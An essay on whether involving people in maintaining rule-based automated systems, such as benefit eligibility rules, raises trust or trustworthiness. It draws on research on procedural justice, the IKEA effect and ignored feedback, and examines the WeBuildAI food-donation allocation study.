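# Does human participation in maintaining rule-based automated systems build trust?

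## Rule-based systems, their maintenance and the meaning of trust

A rule-based system is software that applies explicit if-then conditions, thresholds or point scores to reach a result. Benefit agencies use such systems to decide claims, hospitals use them to warn doctors about risky orders, and network administrators use them to block traffic. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) cites two early examples from the 1960s and 1970s, the expert systems MYCIN and DENDRAL, whose builders tried to capture human expertise in formal rules that a computer could run without oversight.

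Rules of this kind go out of date. Maintenance is the work of writing, testing, correcting, re-tuning and retiring them once the system is in use. Some organisations open part of that work to people outside the technical team, such as the caseworkers who use the software or the claimants whose money depends on it. A common argument for doing so is that people will trust a system more if people like them help maintain it. This argument conflates the claim that participation raises people's trust with the claim that it makes the system deserve more trust. Evidence for one claim may not support the other.

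### One small rule

Suppose an agency pays a heating supplement under this invented rule:

> IF the claimant is 67 or older AND household income is below €1,400 a month AND savings are below €10,000, THEN pay €60 a month. OTHERWISE refuse.

A 71-year-old woman with an income of €1,250 and savings of €4,000 applies. The program compares her age, income and savings with their limits and pays her because she meets all three conditions. If she had savings of €10,500, the program would refuse her, and anyone able to read the rule could tell her why and how far her savings were over the limit.

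A clerk applying the same rules by hand would reach the same result as an automated system. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen illustrate this in *Trustworthy AI* (2023) with a diagram that has one scale from manual to automatic decisions and another from rule-bound to discretionary ones. A box-ticking official and a web form that answers at once are far apart on the first scale, but both are fully rule-bound. Involving a person in the process therefore does not by itself mean that anyone exercises judgement.

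The builders of a model learned from data start instead with past cases, say 50,000 old heating claims and their outcomes. A training program adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs closely match those outcomes, and the agency then applies the weights to new claims. No official writes the €10,000 limit into the model. The model may have learned something close to that limit, and it may also have learned that claimants from one district used to be refused more often. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) draws a similar distinction between algorithms in general, which are instructions that run when triggered, and artificial intelligence, which consists of groups of algorithms that can change in response to learned input.

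Lawyers have found it harder to separate rule-based systems from AI. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System* reports that a recital of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Yet the Commission's guidelines count logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques while excluding "classical heuristic systems", according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the draft guidelines magnified the recital's contradictions about human-written rules. An agency with a large rule engine may therefore be unsure whether the Act's oversight duties apply to it.

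### Why the rule needs upkeep

Suppose parliament raises the income limit to €1,500 from 1 January. Until someone updates the program, it will keep refusing people whose income falls between the old and new limits. Just replacing the number would cause a different error, because a claim made in December and decided in February still falls under the old limit. The rule must therefore apply the limit in force on the date of the claim.

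The system can also start making wrong decisions when the law has not changed. The agency gets its income figures from the tax office, which one spring starts sending gross income instead of net. A man with an income of €1,300 net and €1,560 gross loses his supplement, even though the rule is unchanged and still matches the statute word for word.

Then a case arises that the drafters did not foresee. A fire destroys a pensioner's house, and her insurer pays €80,000 into her account, all of which she will spend on rebuilding. She now fails the savings condition, although nobody who voted for the supplement meant to exclude people in her position.

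Rules can also conflict. Suppose the agency adds one rule that stops the supplement for people who move into a care home, because the home pays for the heating, and another that guarantees existing recipients their payments until the end of March. If a recipient moves into a care home in February, both rules apply to him, with opposite results. Unless someone has set an order of priority, the outcome depends on which rule the program reaches last.

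Machine-learned models also become outdated. Slosser and colleagues observe that a decision officials considered correct when they issued it may later count as wrong after a change in legislation or a court ruling against the practice, and they suggest removing such decisions from the training data. A written rule can be corrected more directly, since a person can find the line and change it. This also makes it realistic to invite caseworkers and claimants to help maintain the rules.

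### Correcting a case and correcting a rule

A caseworker can overturn the refusal and give the pensioner whose house burned down her €60. This is case review, in which a person checks or changes one decision and leaves the rule as it was, so the next fire victim will get the same refusal. If the agency instead amends the condition to exclude insurance payments for a destroyed home, it has carried out rule review, in which a person checks or changes the rule and so all later decisions under it.

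The phrase "human in the loop" blurs case review and rule maintenance. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular algorithmic decision", which is case review. They call this definition problematic but keep it because most regulators think this way. Citing a count by the legal scholar Ben Green, they report that more than forty government policies now require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Wagner and colleagues use the term more broadly, for human oversight, intervention and collaboration at any strategic point in a system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes between trivial monitoring, a single action at the end, and involved interaction, and warns that their outcomes differ vastly. A workable definition must also cover maintenance: a human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person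 must or may act before a decision, or a change to the rules, takes effect.

If an experiment found that claimants trust the heating system more once they know that a caseworker can overturn its refusals, that would not show that they would also trust it more if a panel of claimants reviewed the rules every year. A claimant can ask for an override herself when she needs one, but most claimants will never meet the panel or learn which of its changes affected their claims. Nor would evidence that a panel builds trust show that overrides do. A panel might increase trust by removing a bad limit for everyone, while overrides for those who complain loudest might reduce it.

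Overturning a single decision and changing a rule also affect accuracy differently. A caseworker who wrongly overturns one refusal costs the agency €60 a month, but if a panel wrongly loosens the savings condition, the error is repeated in every claim until someone notices. A person who judges single cases well may also be poor at predicting how a changed condition will affect 50,000 claims.

Case review produces data that can help maintainers. They can use the override rate, the share of a system's alerts or recommendations that users dismiss or reverse, to find rules that need attention, although they cannot determine from the rate alone whether a rule is bad or users are being stubborn.

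Much of the experimental evidence concerns statistical models and case review, where a participant sees a prediction, then accepts or changes it. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical system in this literature as an automated, often data-driven process that gives a human decision maker a recommendation. Applying any of these results to the maintenance of rules requires an argument that the result transfers. If participants reacted to a model's opacity, the finding probably transfers badly, since an official can print the heating rule on a card. A finding may transfer rather well if participants reacted to a wrong answer without seeing any of the mechanism, because a refusal letter looks much the same to its recipient whichever kind of software produced it.

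### Whose trust?

Maintainers write and change the rules. Operators, such as a caseworker or a doctor who receives an alert, use the results in their work. Decision subjects are the people the system makes decisions about. The general public pays for public systems, votes on them, and reads about them when they fail.

Vereschak and colleagues use three of these categories under slightly different names (practitioners, users and decision subjects) and find that research on trust has focused on direct users. One reason to expect the groups to differ is a survey by Jakesch and colleagues, cited in the same paper, in which people who work on AI rated responsible-AI values as less important, on average, than the general public did.

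The groups matter especially when studying participation, because taking part moves people between them. A claimant who joins a rules panel in effect becomes a maintainer. She sees test results, gets to know the staff and gains a stake in the outcome. If her trust rises, that is evidence about maintainers. If ten of an agency's 50,000 claimants join the panel, the other 49,990 have no such experience, and they are usually the people whose trust the agency hoped to gain.

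### Trust, reliance and what deserves them

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system when its errors could leave them worse off. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See contrast this with the most widely used definition in management research, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

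Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that sequence, measured by how often people follow the system's output. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. One practitioner whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed said that users may follow a recommendation because they "have no other solutions". The concept hardly fits decision subjects, since our claimant never chose the software that decides her claim. Her trust might show in whether she applies or appeals a refusal, but both have many other causes, so measuring trust needs its own methods.

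Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, and of the people who run it, that justify relying on them, such as accuracy, lawfulness and the correction of errors. Lee and See equate it more narrowly with the automation's capabilities. Their definition suits an autopilot better than a benefit rule, because a benefit rule may accurately apply an unlawful limit.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs. Lee and See call trust overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. They also define resolution and specificity, which are well suited to studying maintenance. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if the gross-income fault doubles the number of wrong refusals and the caseworkers' confidence barely moves. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of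 the system or a particular time. A caseworker whose trust is highly specific relies on the age test while doubting the savings test, and changes her mind about the savings test after the repair. Users need this specificity when people keep editing the rules, because last year's experience with them may no longer apply.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill denies that more trust is a sensible goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at TEDxHousesofParliament, she proposes aiming for more trust in the trustworthy "but not in the untrustworthy". Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies the idea to polls. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes towards whole professions and do not show which doctor or journalist deserves belief. For O'Neill, people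 need to judge whether a particular person is honest, competent and reliable in a specific matter.

Trust and trustworthiness can each be high or low, independently of the other, which gives four combinations. For the heating rule they might look like this:

| | The rules deserve little trust | The rules deserve much trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust is high** | Misplaced trust: claimants accept refusals that rest on the wrong income figure | Well-placed trust: claimants accept correct refusals and query the odd strange one |
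| **Trust is low** | Warranted distrust: claimants appeal in large numbers and mostly win | Misplaced mistrust: eligible people don't apply, and caseworkers recheck correct results by hand |

As examples of misplaced trust, O'Neill mentions the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their examples of misplaced mistrust are the parents who refused the MMR vaccine (O'Neill) and the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits (Lee and See). Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even though it performs better than the alternative, is also a form of misplaced mistrust. The handbook chapter *Trust in Institutions and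 Governance* (2020) treats warranted distrust as a reasonable response to institutions that do not adopt policies to make themselves trustworthy, especially for people from groups with a history of oppression.

Participation can change how trustworthy a system is or how much people trust it. If the agency sets up and publicises a claimants' panel but ignores its advice, claimants will probably move from warranted distrust to misplaced trust. They are then worse off, because they stop appealing refusals that they would have won. If a panel repairs the savings condition without publicity, the rules improve but nobody's attitude changes. O'Neill sees something like this second pattern in public life. She says that over two or three decades institutions became more accountable on paper while polls mostly showed falling trust, and she attributes this partly to new systems of accountability that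 gave outsiders little information they could use. She presents this as a puzzle that needs research, and the correlation could have many causes, but it gives reason to doubt that better maintenance builds trust by itself.

### Can anyone trust a program?

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, and some of the disagreement bears directly on software. Slosser and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, nobody can trust a machine. On their account, trust adds a moral element to reliance, in that the person who trusts believes the other has a commitment and is ready to feel betrayed if the other breaks it. A clock has no commitments, so we only rely on it. A citizen can trust a caseworker or an institution to handle a certain task, and the software affects that trust only through how the institution uses it. They prefer to speak of the "trustworthy use of AI" rather than trustworthy AI.

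Lee and See agree that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people respond to technology socially anyway. They also point to laboratory and workplace studies that have measured an attitude towards machines that predicts reliance on them. That seems enough to justify calling this attitude trust for practical purposes. But an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See recount, suggests that it doesn't behave quite like trust between people. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they thought was a human colleague (in reality the same controller). Participants' beliefs about how others saw them influenced delegation to the supposed colleague but not to the machine, while trust predicted delegation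 to the machine more strongly. Findings about trust between colleagues, or between managers and staff, therefore need checking before anyone applies them to software.

The two positions are closer than they look when the system is rule-based. People chose the €10,000 limit and decide whether to correct it, so a claimant who feels betrayed by the rule can feel betrayed by those people. If trust is mainly trust in people, it could depend a good deal on who maintains the rules.

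Vereschak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from interviews with seven practitioners who build or manage AI systems for risk-sensitive decisions and seven decision subjects. Five of the decision subjects had encountered such a system in a job application, one in a loan application and one when seeking access to a service. The researchers mainly concluded that other people influence trust in a system more than its features do. Practitioners said that users trust a system if they trust the team behind it or hear good reports from other users. Decision subjects talked about the people who use the system on them. Most interviewees thought certification was helpful, but for several of them its value depended on whether they trusted the body that issued the certificate.

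"More" here reflects what fourteen people emphasised in conversations of about fifty minutes; the researchers did not measure the size of either influence. They recruited partly through friends and colleagues, four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering, and no practitioner described a rule-based system. The study is good evidence that people think about trust in this way, but rather weak evidence about what would change their trust.

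Its most useful result for maintenance may be that several practitioners highly valued openness about how the development team works, while no decision subject mentioned it in connection with trust. The decision subjects complained about having no influence and about being "statistics" or simply "filtered out". Part of what they lacked was voice, the chance to state a view to those who decide, whether or not it changes the result. But one loan applicant wanted the chance to "negotiate and influence" the decision, and an agency can give claimants voice without giving them that chance.

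## Why taking part might raise confidence

People who recommend participation give at least five arguments for why it should raise trust, and each can be applied to the panel of ten claimants who review the heating rules every year. The arguments rest on different premises, so different results would count against each one.

| Argument | Premises | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
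|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Participants meet cases that the designers never saw. If they can change the rules, wrong decisions become rarer, and people notice. | Errors fall first. Trust rises afterwards, also among people who never took part. | Trust rises with no fall in errors, or errors fall and trust stays where it was. |
| **Control** | People fear a loss less when they can act to prevent it. A say over the rules lets them act. | Participants think a wrong refusal less likely than other claimants do. | Participants feel in control but rate the risk as high as everyone else does. |
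| **Voice** | People judge a procedure partly by whether they could state their view. They trust authorities whose procedures seem fair. | Trust rises even among people whose proposals fail. | Only people who got the change they wanted trust the system more. |
| **Ownership** | People value what they helped to make, and they rely more readily on what they value. | Participants trust their own rules more than equally good rules by others. | Participants trust both equally. |
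| **Accountability** | A maintainer who answers for errors under her own name takes more care, and people know this. | Trust rises if the named person can lose something when a rule goes wrong. | A name on the letter has the same effect with no sanction behind it. |

If the knowledge argument is right, participation makes the system better, and trust rises because the rules have come to deserve it. The control, voice and ownership arguments don't require any improvement. A panel that met every year and never changed a condition could still make its members feel safer, better treated and proud of the rules. The accountability argument depends on whether the sanctions are real. An official who can lose her post over a bad rule has a reason to look for bad rules, and this gives claimants who know about the sanction a reason to trust her.

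The agency can't tell from a rise in trust alone which argument is right. It would learn more from seeing whose trust rose, because ownership can only affect the ten people on the panel, whereas fewer wrong refusals could affect all 50,000 claimants.

### Knowledge, control and sanctions

A caseworker who hears about the pensioner's fire learns something that the drafters of the savings condition did not know. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) makes a similar point about learned models: end users may notice when a system in use starts to perform worse, for instance because conditions no longer match its training data. The switch from net to gross income is a comparable change for a rule-based system, and the man who lost his supplement had good reason to notice it early.

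The weaker premise is that people notice the repair and trust the system more because of it. Someone who gets one decision a year would hardly notice if the error rate halved. Even noticing may not be enough. In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment with a simulated face detector, participants could tell whether its accuracy had risen or fallen over three rounds, but the researchers detected no effect of that change on trust. (All participants saw the same total number of errors, so the experiment says little about accurate systems compared with inaccurate ones.)

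People can feel in control of things they don't control, which is a problem for the control argument. The psychologist Ellen Langer showed this with lottery tickets in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Some buyers picked their own one-dollar ticket and others were given one. When later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Similarly, a panel member who chooses between two savings limits may worry less about wrong refusals even if neither limit makes them rarer. A power to block new rules would be different, since it could prevent some of the losses she fears.

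The accountability argument fits the view of Slosser and colleagues that trust involves a commitment, because an official, unlike a program, can break one. But O'Neill observed that trust mostly fell while institutions became more accountable on paper, which is a problem for any version of the argument in which accountability means only a duty to report. A good test would put the same official's name on every refusal letter and vary only whether she faces consequences for a faulty rule.

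### Experiments on voice

Research on voice began with legal disputes. In 1975, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published studies of how people judge the fairness of courtroom procedures as well as verdicts. Psychologists call the fairness of how a decision is made procedural justice, and the fairness of what each person receives distributive justice. *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012) summarises Thibaut and Walker's argument that disputants see a procedure as fair when they have process control, meaning that they can voice their concerns to try to influence the outcome. Researchers soon applied the idea to the workplace, according to the historical review *Procedural Justice*.

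The idea of process control doesn't explain why people want to speak. If they only want to improve their chances, they would gain nothing from a panel without influence. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates who were about to work towards a set goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke afterwards couldn't change the goal, but they still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke. Those who spoke beforehand judged it fairest. A feeling of control explained only part of the effect of speaking.

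This design is useful for planning a panel because it roughly separates two effects. The difference between speaking too late and never speaking shows the value of voice without influence, and the difference between speaking early and speaking too late shows what the prospect of influence adds. Both were positive. However, the study measured rated fairness among students with little at stake, who were reacting to a goal for themselves rather than a rule for thousands of people.

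The chance to speak may matter even to people who don't use it. The thesis *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, distinguished having the chance to speak from actually speaking. The chance to speak predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If this holds outside the laboratory, an open invitation to comment on draft rules might matter to claimants who never comment, as long as they know about it.

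The link from fairness to trust needs separate support. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, draw on earlier studies to argue that distributive justice matters more for people's satisfaction with a result, while procedural justice matters more for how they evaluate the system or institution that produced it. A refused claimant could therefore stay annoyed about her €60 and still think better of the agency. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also argue that people react more strongly to procedure when the outcome disappoints them. Voice would then be most valuable among people whose claims are refused.

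Other experiments are less encouraging for a benefits agency. *Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007) reports two experiments in which voice had less influence on people's judgements when they depended heavily on the authority's decision. The paper suggests that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. A pensioner who can't heat her flat without the supplement surely depends heavily on the agency's decision, so results from students may overstate how much voice would influence her judgement.

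Giving only a few people a say may also make those left out react badly. *How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants responded worst when they had no say but another participant did, in a setting that raised suspicions of bias because the experimenter and the favoured participant both belonged to another group. An agency that gives ten people a say and leaves out 49,990 might provoke this reaction if the ten seem to be the agency's friends.

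### Valuing what one helped to make

The best-known evidence for the ownership argument comes from consumer research. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had some of their 52 participants assemble a plain storage box and the others inspect the same box ready-made. Each participant then bid for the box. The researchers drew a random price and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least that much, so the best strategy was to bid honestly. Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the others' $0.48. Builders couldn't customise the box, so they weren't bidding more for something closer to their own taste.

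In a further experiment with 106 participants, people who folded origami frogs and cranes bid $0.23 on average for their own work. Other people bid $0.05 for the same pieces and $0.27 for pieces by experienced folders. In an additional group of 14, the folders bid $0.19 and guessed that an average student would bid $0.21, so they apparently didn't realise that they were overvaluing their work. A rules panel could easily make the same mistake. Its members might like their amendment, assume that other claimants will too, and report to the agency that confidence has risen.

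The effect seems to depend on finishing the job. Norton and colleagues asked 118 people to bid on small Lego sets, both their own and a partner's. People who had built their set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for the partner's. People who had built their set and then taken it apart bid $0.43 for it and $0.29 for the partner's, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a last experiment with 39 people, those who had finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, and those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59. The second group may have bid less partly because they would have to finish the box themselves, although little work remained.

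Maintenance work is often left unfinished or later reversed. A panel member may spend months on a new savings condition that never gets through testing, or that parliament replaces a year later. Going by these results, she might then feel no special attachment to the rules. Norton and colleagues also suggest that joint projects may spread ownership over many contributors and so weaken its effect on each, which would apply to a panel of ten.

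People may also pay more for something they made without trusting it more. Somebody can be fond of a shelf she built and still not put her best china on it. A follow-up paper by Mochon, Norton and Ariely, *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, links the effect to feelings of competence. If the extra value comes from how the maker feels about herself, it isn't evidence about the quality of what she made. A panel member's pride in her amendment might even make her slower to see its faults, which would be a problem because the panel's job is to find faults.

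### Asking and then ignoring the answer

Having a say can also backfire. Robert Folger reported an early case in 1977. In his experiment, a supposed manager divided the pay for a task among boys. When the division stayed unfair even though the boys could comment on it, having a say could make their reaction worse. Psychologists later called this the frustration effect.

In *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) looked separately at whether a team leader considered members' input and how much influence members had on the decision. According to Honeycutt and colleagues' summary of the study, people trusted a leader more if the leader actively considered their input, and were more confident afterwards that the decision was correct. They lost trust if the leader ignored them. The distinction between consideration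 and influence matters for a panel because an agency can consider a proposal seriously and still reject it.

*Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2011) reports the experiment closest to rule review, because its participants chose between rules. An "agent" had 12 points, worth $1.50 each, and could make a transfer of 0 to 12 points to a "principal", who earned two points for every point transferred. The cost to the agent depended on which of five rules was in force. Some rules made small transfers cheap, and others made medium or large ones cheap. Both players first picked the rule they preferred. The principal could then pay a fee to see the agent's choice, and made the final decision on which rule applied.

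The principal asked the agent and adopted the agent's rule in 22.5% of cases, asked but then imposed a different rule in 24.5%, and never asked in 53%. Compared with agents who were asked and got their rule, agents who were never asked transferred 28% less, and agents who were asked and then overruled transferred 46% less.

That last gap might overstate the effect of being ignored, for two reasons. Principals chose whether to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. And a principal who never asked could have picked the agent's favourite rule by luck, while overruled agents never got theirs. The transfers also measure cooperation, which is related to trust but isn't the same thing.

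Of the principals who overruled the agent, 60% said their own rule was better, because it was fairer or would pay more, and only 4% said they wanted to keep control. An agency's lawyers would probably also think their own draft was better. A consultation can fail in this way even if the people who run it aren't cynical.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lind, Kanfer and Earley, whose students preferred speaking too late to not speaking at all. Expectations may explain the difference. A student who spoke after the experimenter had fixed the goal had little reason to expect a change, whereas an overruled agent had stated a preference that the principal saw, was free to adopt, and rejected. In 1996, Kees van den Bos, Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke found that people's reactions to voice depended on whether they had expected it. (Honeycutt and colleagues cite that paper as evidence on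 ignored feedback, which it did not test.) If expectations are the reason, an agency can avoid much of the damage by saying in advance which rules the panel can change and by giving reasons for each proposal it rejects.

All of this research concerns reactions to people. Honeycutt and colleagues expected the same pattern with software, but participants who corrected their face detector trusted it less than those who didn't, whether or not the detector improved. Correcting errors may have made them more memorable. Drafting a rule with other people differs from correcting outputs one by one, so this result doesn't predict how panels would affect trust, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying research on teams to software.

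### Is trust without improvement manipulation?

An agency can win claimants' misplaced trust by publicising a panel it never intends to listen to. A critic would call this manipulation, because the agency has given claimants no reason to rely on the rules more.

A common reply is that being heard has value in itself. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) review three models of why people care about fairness at work. In the instrumental model, people want fair procedures because these bring better outcomes; in the relational model, because fair treatment shows them that they are valued members of a group; and in the moral virtues model, because they think fairness is right. If only the instrumental model were true, a panel without influence would not give its members what they wanted. The students who spoke too late to affect the decision and still thought the procedure fairer are evidence that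 people want something besides influence, which an official can provide by listening properly.

That is a good defence of listening, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, who objected to the trust that follows. A claimant who puts her case to the panel and gets a considered answer has some reason to trust the agency to listen again, but she hasn't learned whether the €10,000 limit suits people in her position. Her trust is well placed if it leads her to appeal more readily. But if she stops appealing because she thinks such attentive people must have got the rules right, she has been misled, even if nobody intended it.

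A reasonable test of these arguments is whether members' confidence would survive disclosure. The agency could publish how many of the panel's proposals it adopted and whether wrong refusals became rarer. Members who valued a sincere hearing could learn that the agency adopted none of their proposals and still think it had treated them decently. Members of the sham panel would learn that nobody had meant to consider their proposals, and they might react as the overruled agents did in Corgnet and Hernán-González's experiment. The ownership and control arguments are weaker than the voice argument. There is nothing wrong with enjoying the work, but neither pride in a rule nor imagined power over it is a reason to rely on it.

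The critic does overlook misplaced mistrust. If the heating rules are accurate, a panel that merely makes wary pensioners feel heard could persuade eligible ones to apply, leaving them €60 a month better off. They would be right to rely on the rules, but feeling heard is a poor reason to do so, because it would lead them to rely on bad rules too. The agency therefore needs to know how often its rules are wrong before it can say whether more trust would make the public better off.

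## Choosing who takes part

An agency's estimate of how often its rules go wrong depends on whom it asks. Suppose the heating agency hasn't yet filled the ten seats on its panel. It could offer them to experts in benefit law and statistics, to the caseworkers who use the program every day, to claimants, or to people elected by claimants or appointed by a pensioners' charity.

Experts can work out how a change would affect many cases at once. A statistician with the agency's data can count the claimants whose savings fall between €10,000 and €11,000, and a lawyer can say whether excluding insurance payments would need a change in the statute. Neither is likely to hear about the pensioner's fire unless someone tells them, but caseworkers do. Caseworkers also handle enough claims to notice that refusals jumped when the tax office switched to gross income, whereas a single claimant might put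 their own refusal down to bad luck. But caseworkers only meet people who apply, and they may favour a rule because it needs fewer documents and so reduces their workload.

Claimants know what happened after the letter arrived, such as who misread the savings question and who stopped heating the bedroom, but each knows mainly her own case. Pensioners who gave up on the form could say most about what is wrong with it, but the agency has no list of them. A charity with a helpline may hear from some of them and pass on what they say.

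Knowing about people's problems doesn't entitle anyone to speak for them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several ways one person can represent others. A representative may resemble them, or they may have authorised her to act and be able to remove her. A panel drawn by lot has some claim to resemble the people it represents, while an elected panel has their authority. A claimant who answers an email invitation has neither, since nobody chose her and people who answer such emails probably differ from those who don't.

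Who takes part matters less for some tasks than for others. A report that the savings condition wrongly affects fire victims is equally good whoever makes it. But deciding whether to pay a little to many households or more to a few moves money between claimants, and volunteers have no mandate to make that choice for the other 49,990 claimants.

Choosing a small panel by lot doesn't guarantee that it will resemble the claimants either. If one claimant in 25 has an irregular income, a random panel of ten has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. The agency could reserve a seat for such a claimant, but then someone has to decide which other groups deserve one.

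### Food donations and models that vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give several groups a direct say in an allocation rule. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the nonprofit when they have surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers sometimes handled more than 100 donations a day and often chose recipients for convenience, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted software that would spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how much extra driving to accept for the sake of fairness.

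The researchers recruited 23 participants (one of them a couple who took part together): the three employees who oversaw matching, plus people from eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers. Each participant could then build a model of their own priorities, in these steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders. They included travel time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood that an organisation serves, and the number of weeks since its last donation.
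2. Participants saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and picked one from each pair. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor.
3. Participants wrote an explicit rule by assigning points to the same factors on paper. They tried the rule on a few pairs and adjusted it.
4. Participants answered 50 new pairs, so that the researchers could check how well each model predicted their choices. They then chose between their two models without knowing which was which.

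In the third step, people with no background in programming write explicit rules themselves. Of the 15 participants who chose between their explicit rule and the learned model, five preferred the rule and ten preferred the model. For the 14 with complete answers, the learned models predicted 83% of the new choices on average and the explicit rules 78%. Many participants had built the learned model last, when their views had settled, so the comparison slightly favours it. One man kept his explicit rule even though it predicted only 76% of his choices, against 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

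The method also changed what people said they wanted. One employee's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers to the pairs favoured short trips because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She eventually chose the learned model. Even an agency that picks its panel members carefully can therefore get different rules from the same people, depending on how it asks them.

For each donation, every model then ranked all the eligible recipients, and the program combined the rankings with the Borda voting rule. If there are *m* options, this rule gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k*. With three options, for example, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. All participants but one thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave 46 of every 100 votes to the staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers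 and 11 to donors.

An invented vote on three food pantries shows how this works. For simplicity, everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | A, B, C | 22 | 11 | 0 |
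| **Total** | **100** | | **114** | **119** | **67** |

Pantry B wins, although 57 of the 100 votes put pantry A first, because the Borda rule favours options that nobody much dislikes. A simple majority vote would have sent the food to A. Choosing a voting rule means deciding whose wishes prevail, and so does dividing the votes within each group. Three employees shared 46 votes and eight recipient organisations shared 24, so one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

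### What the food-rescue study found

*WeBuildAI* reports that in interviews, all participants said the nonprofit's openness and its inclusion of several groups had improved their trust in both the algorithm and the organisation. Eight came to see the organisation more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still trusted the algorithm, but she was glad that a dispatcher would make the final decision. A donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

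The people interviewed were maintainers in the sense that they had all helped build the system they were judging. The researchers who interviewed them had built it with them, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore can't show how a food pantry that wasn't involved would react.

The researchers also ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all, fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the neighbourhoods served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

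A program that picked recipients at random scored 32 on the Gini index, so almost any software would have spread the food more evenly than busy dispatchers did. The more even spread is therefore weak evidence that participation improved the allocation. The shift towards poorer areas is more convincing, since random choice wouldn't produce it. But the researchers didn't test a second algorithm that they had designed alone, with a sensible weight on poverty, so the study can't show that participation caused even that shift. The simulation also couldn't show whether volunteers would have agreed to drive the new routes.

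The people who eat the food had no models of their own, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually didn't know how the food reached them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them because of privacy. Leaving them out is understandable for a first trial, but it means the decision subjects were pantries and shelters rather than the people they feed. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to recruiting volunteers, and the average household income among those who answered the survey was $65,700.

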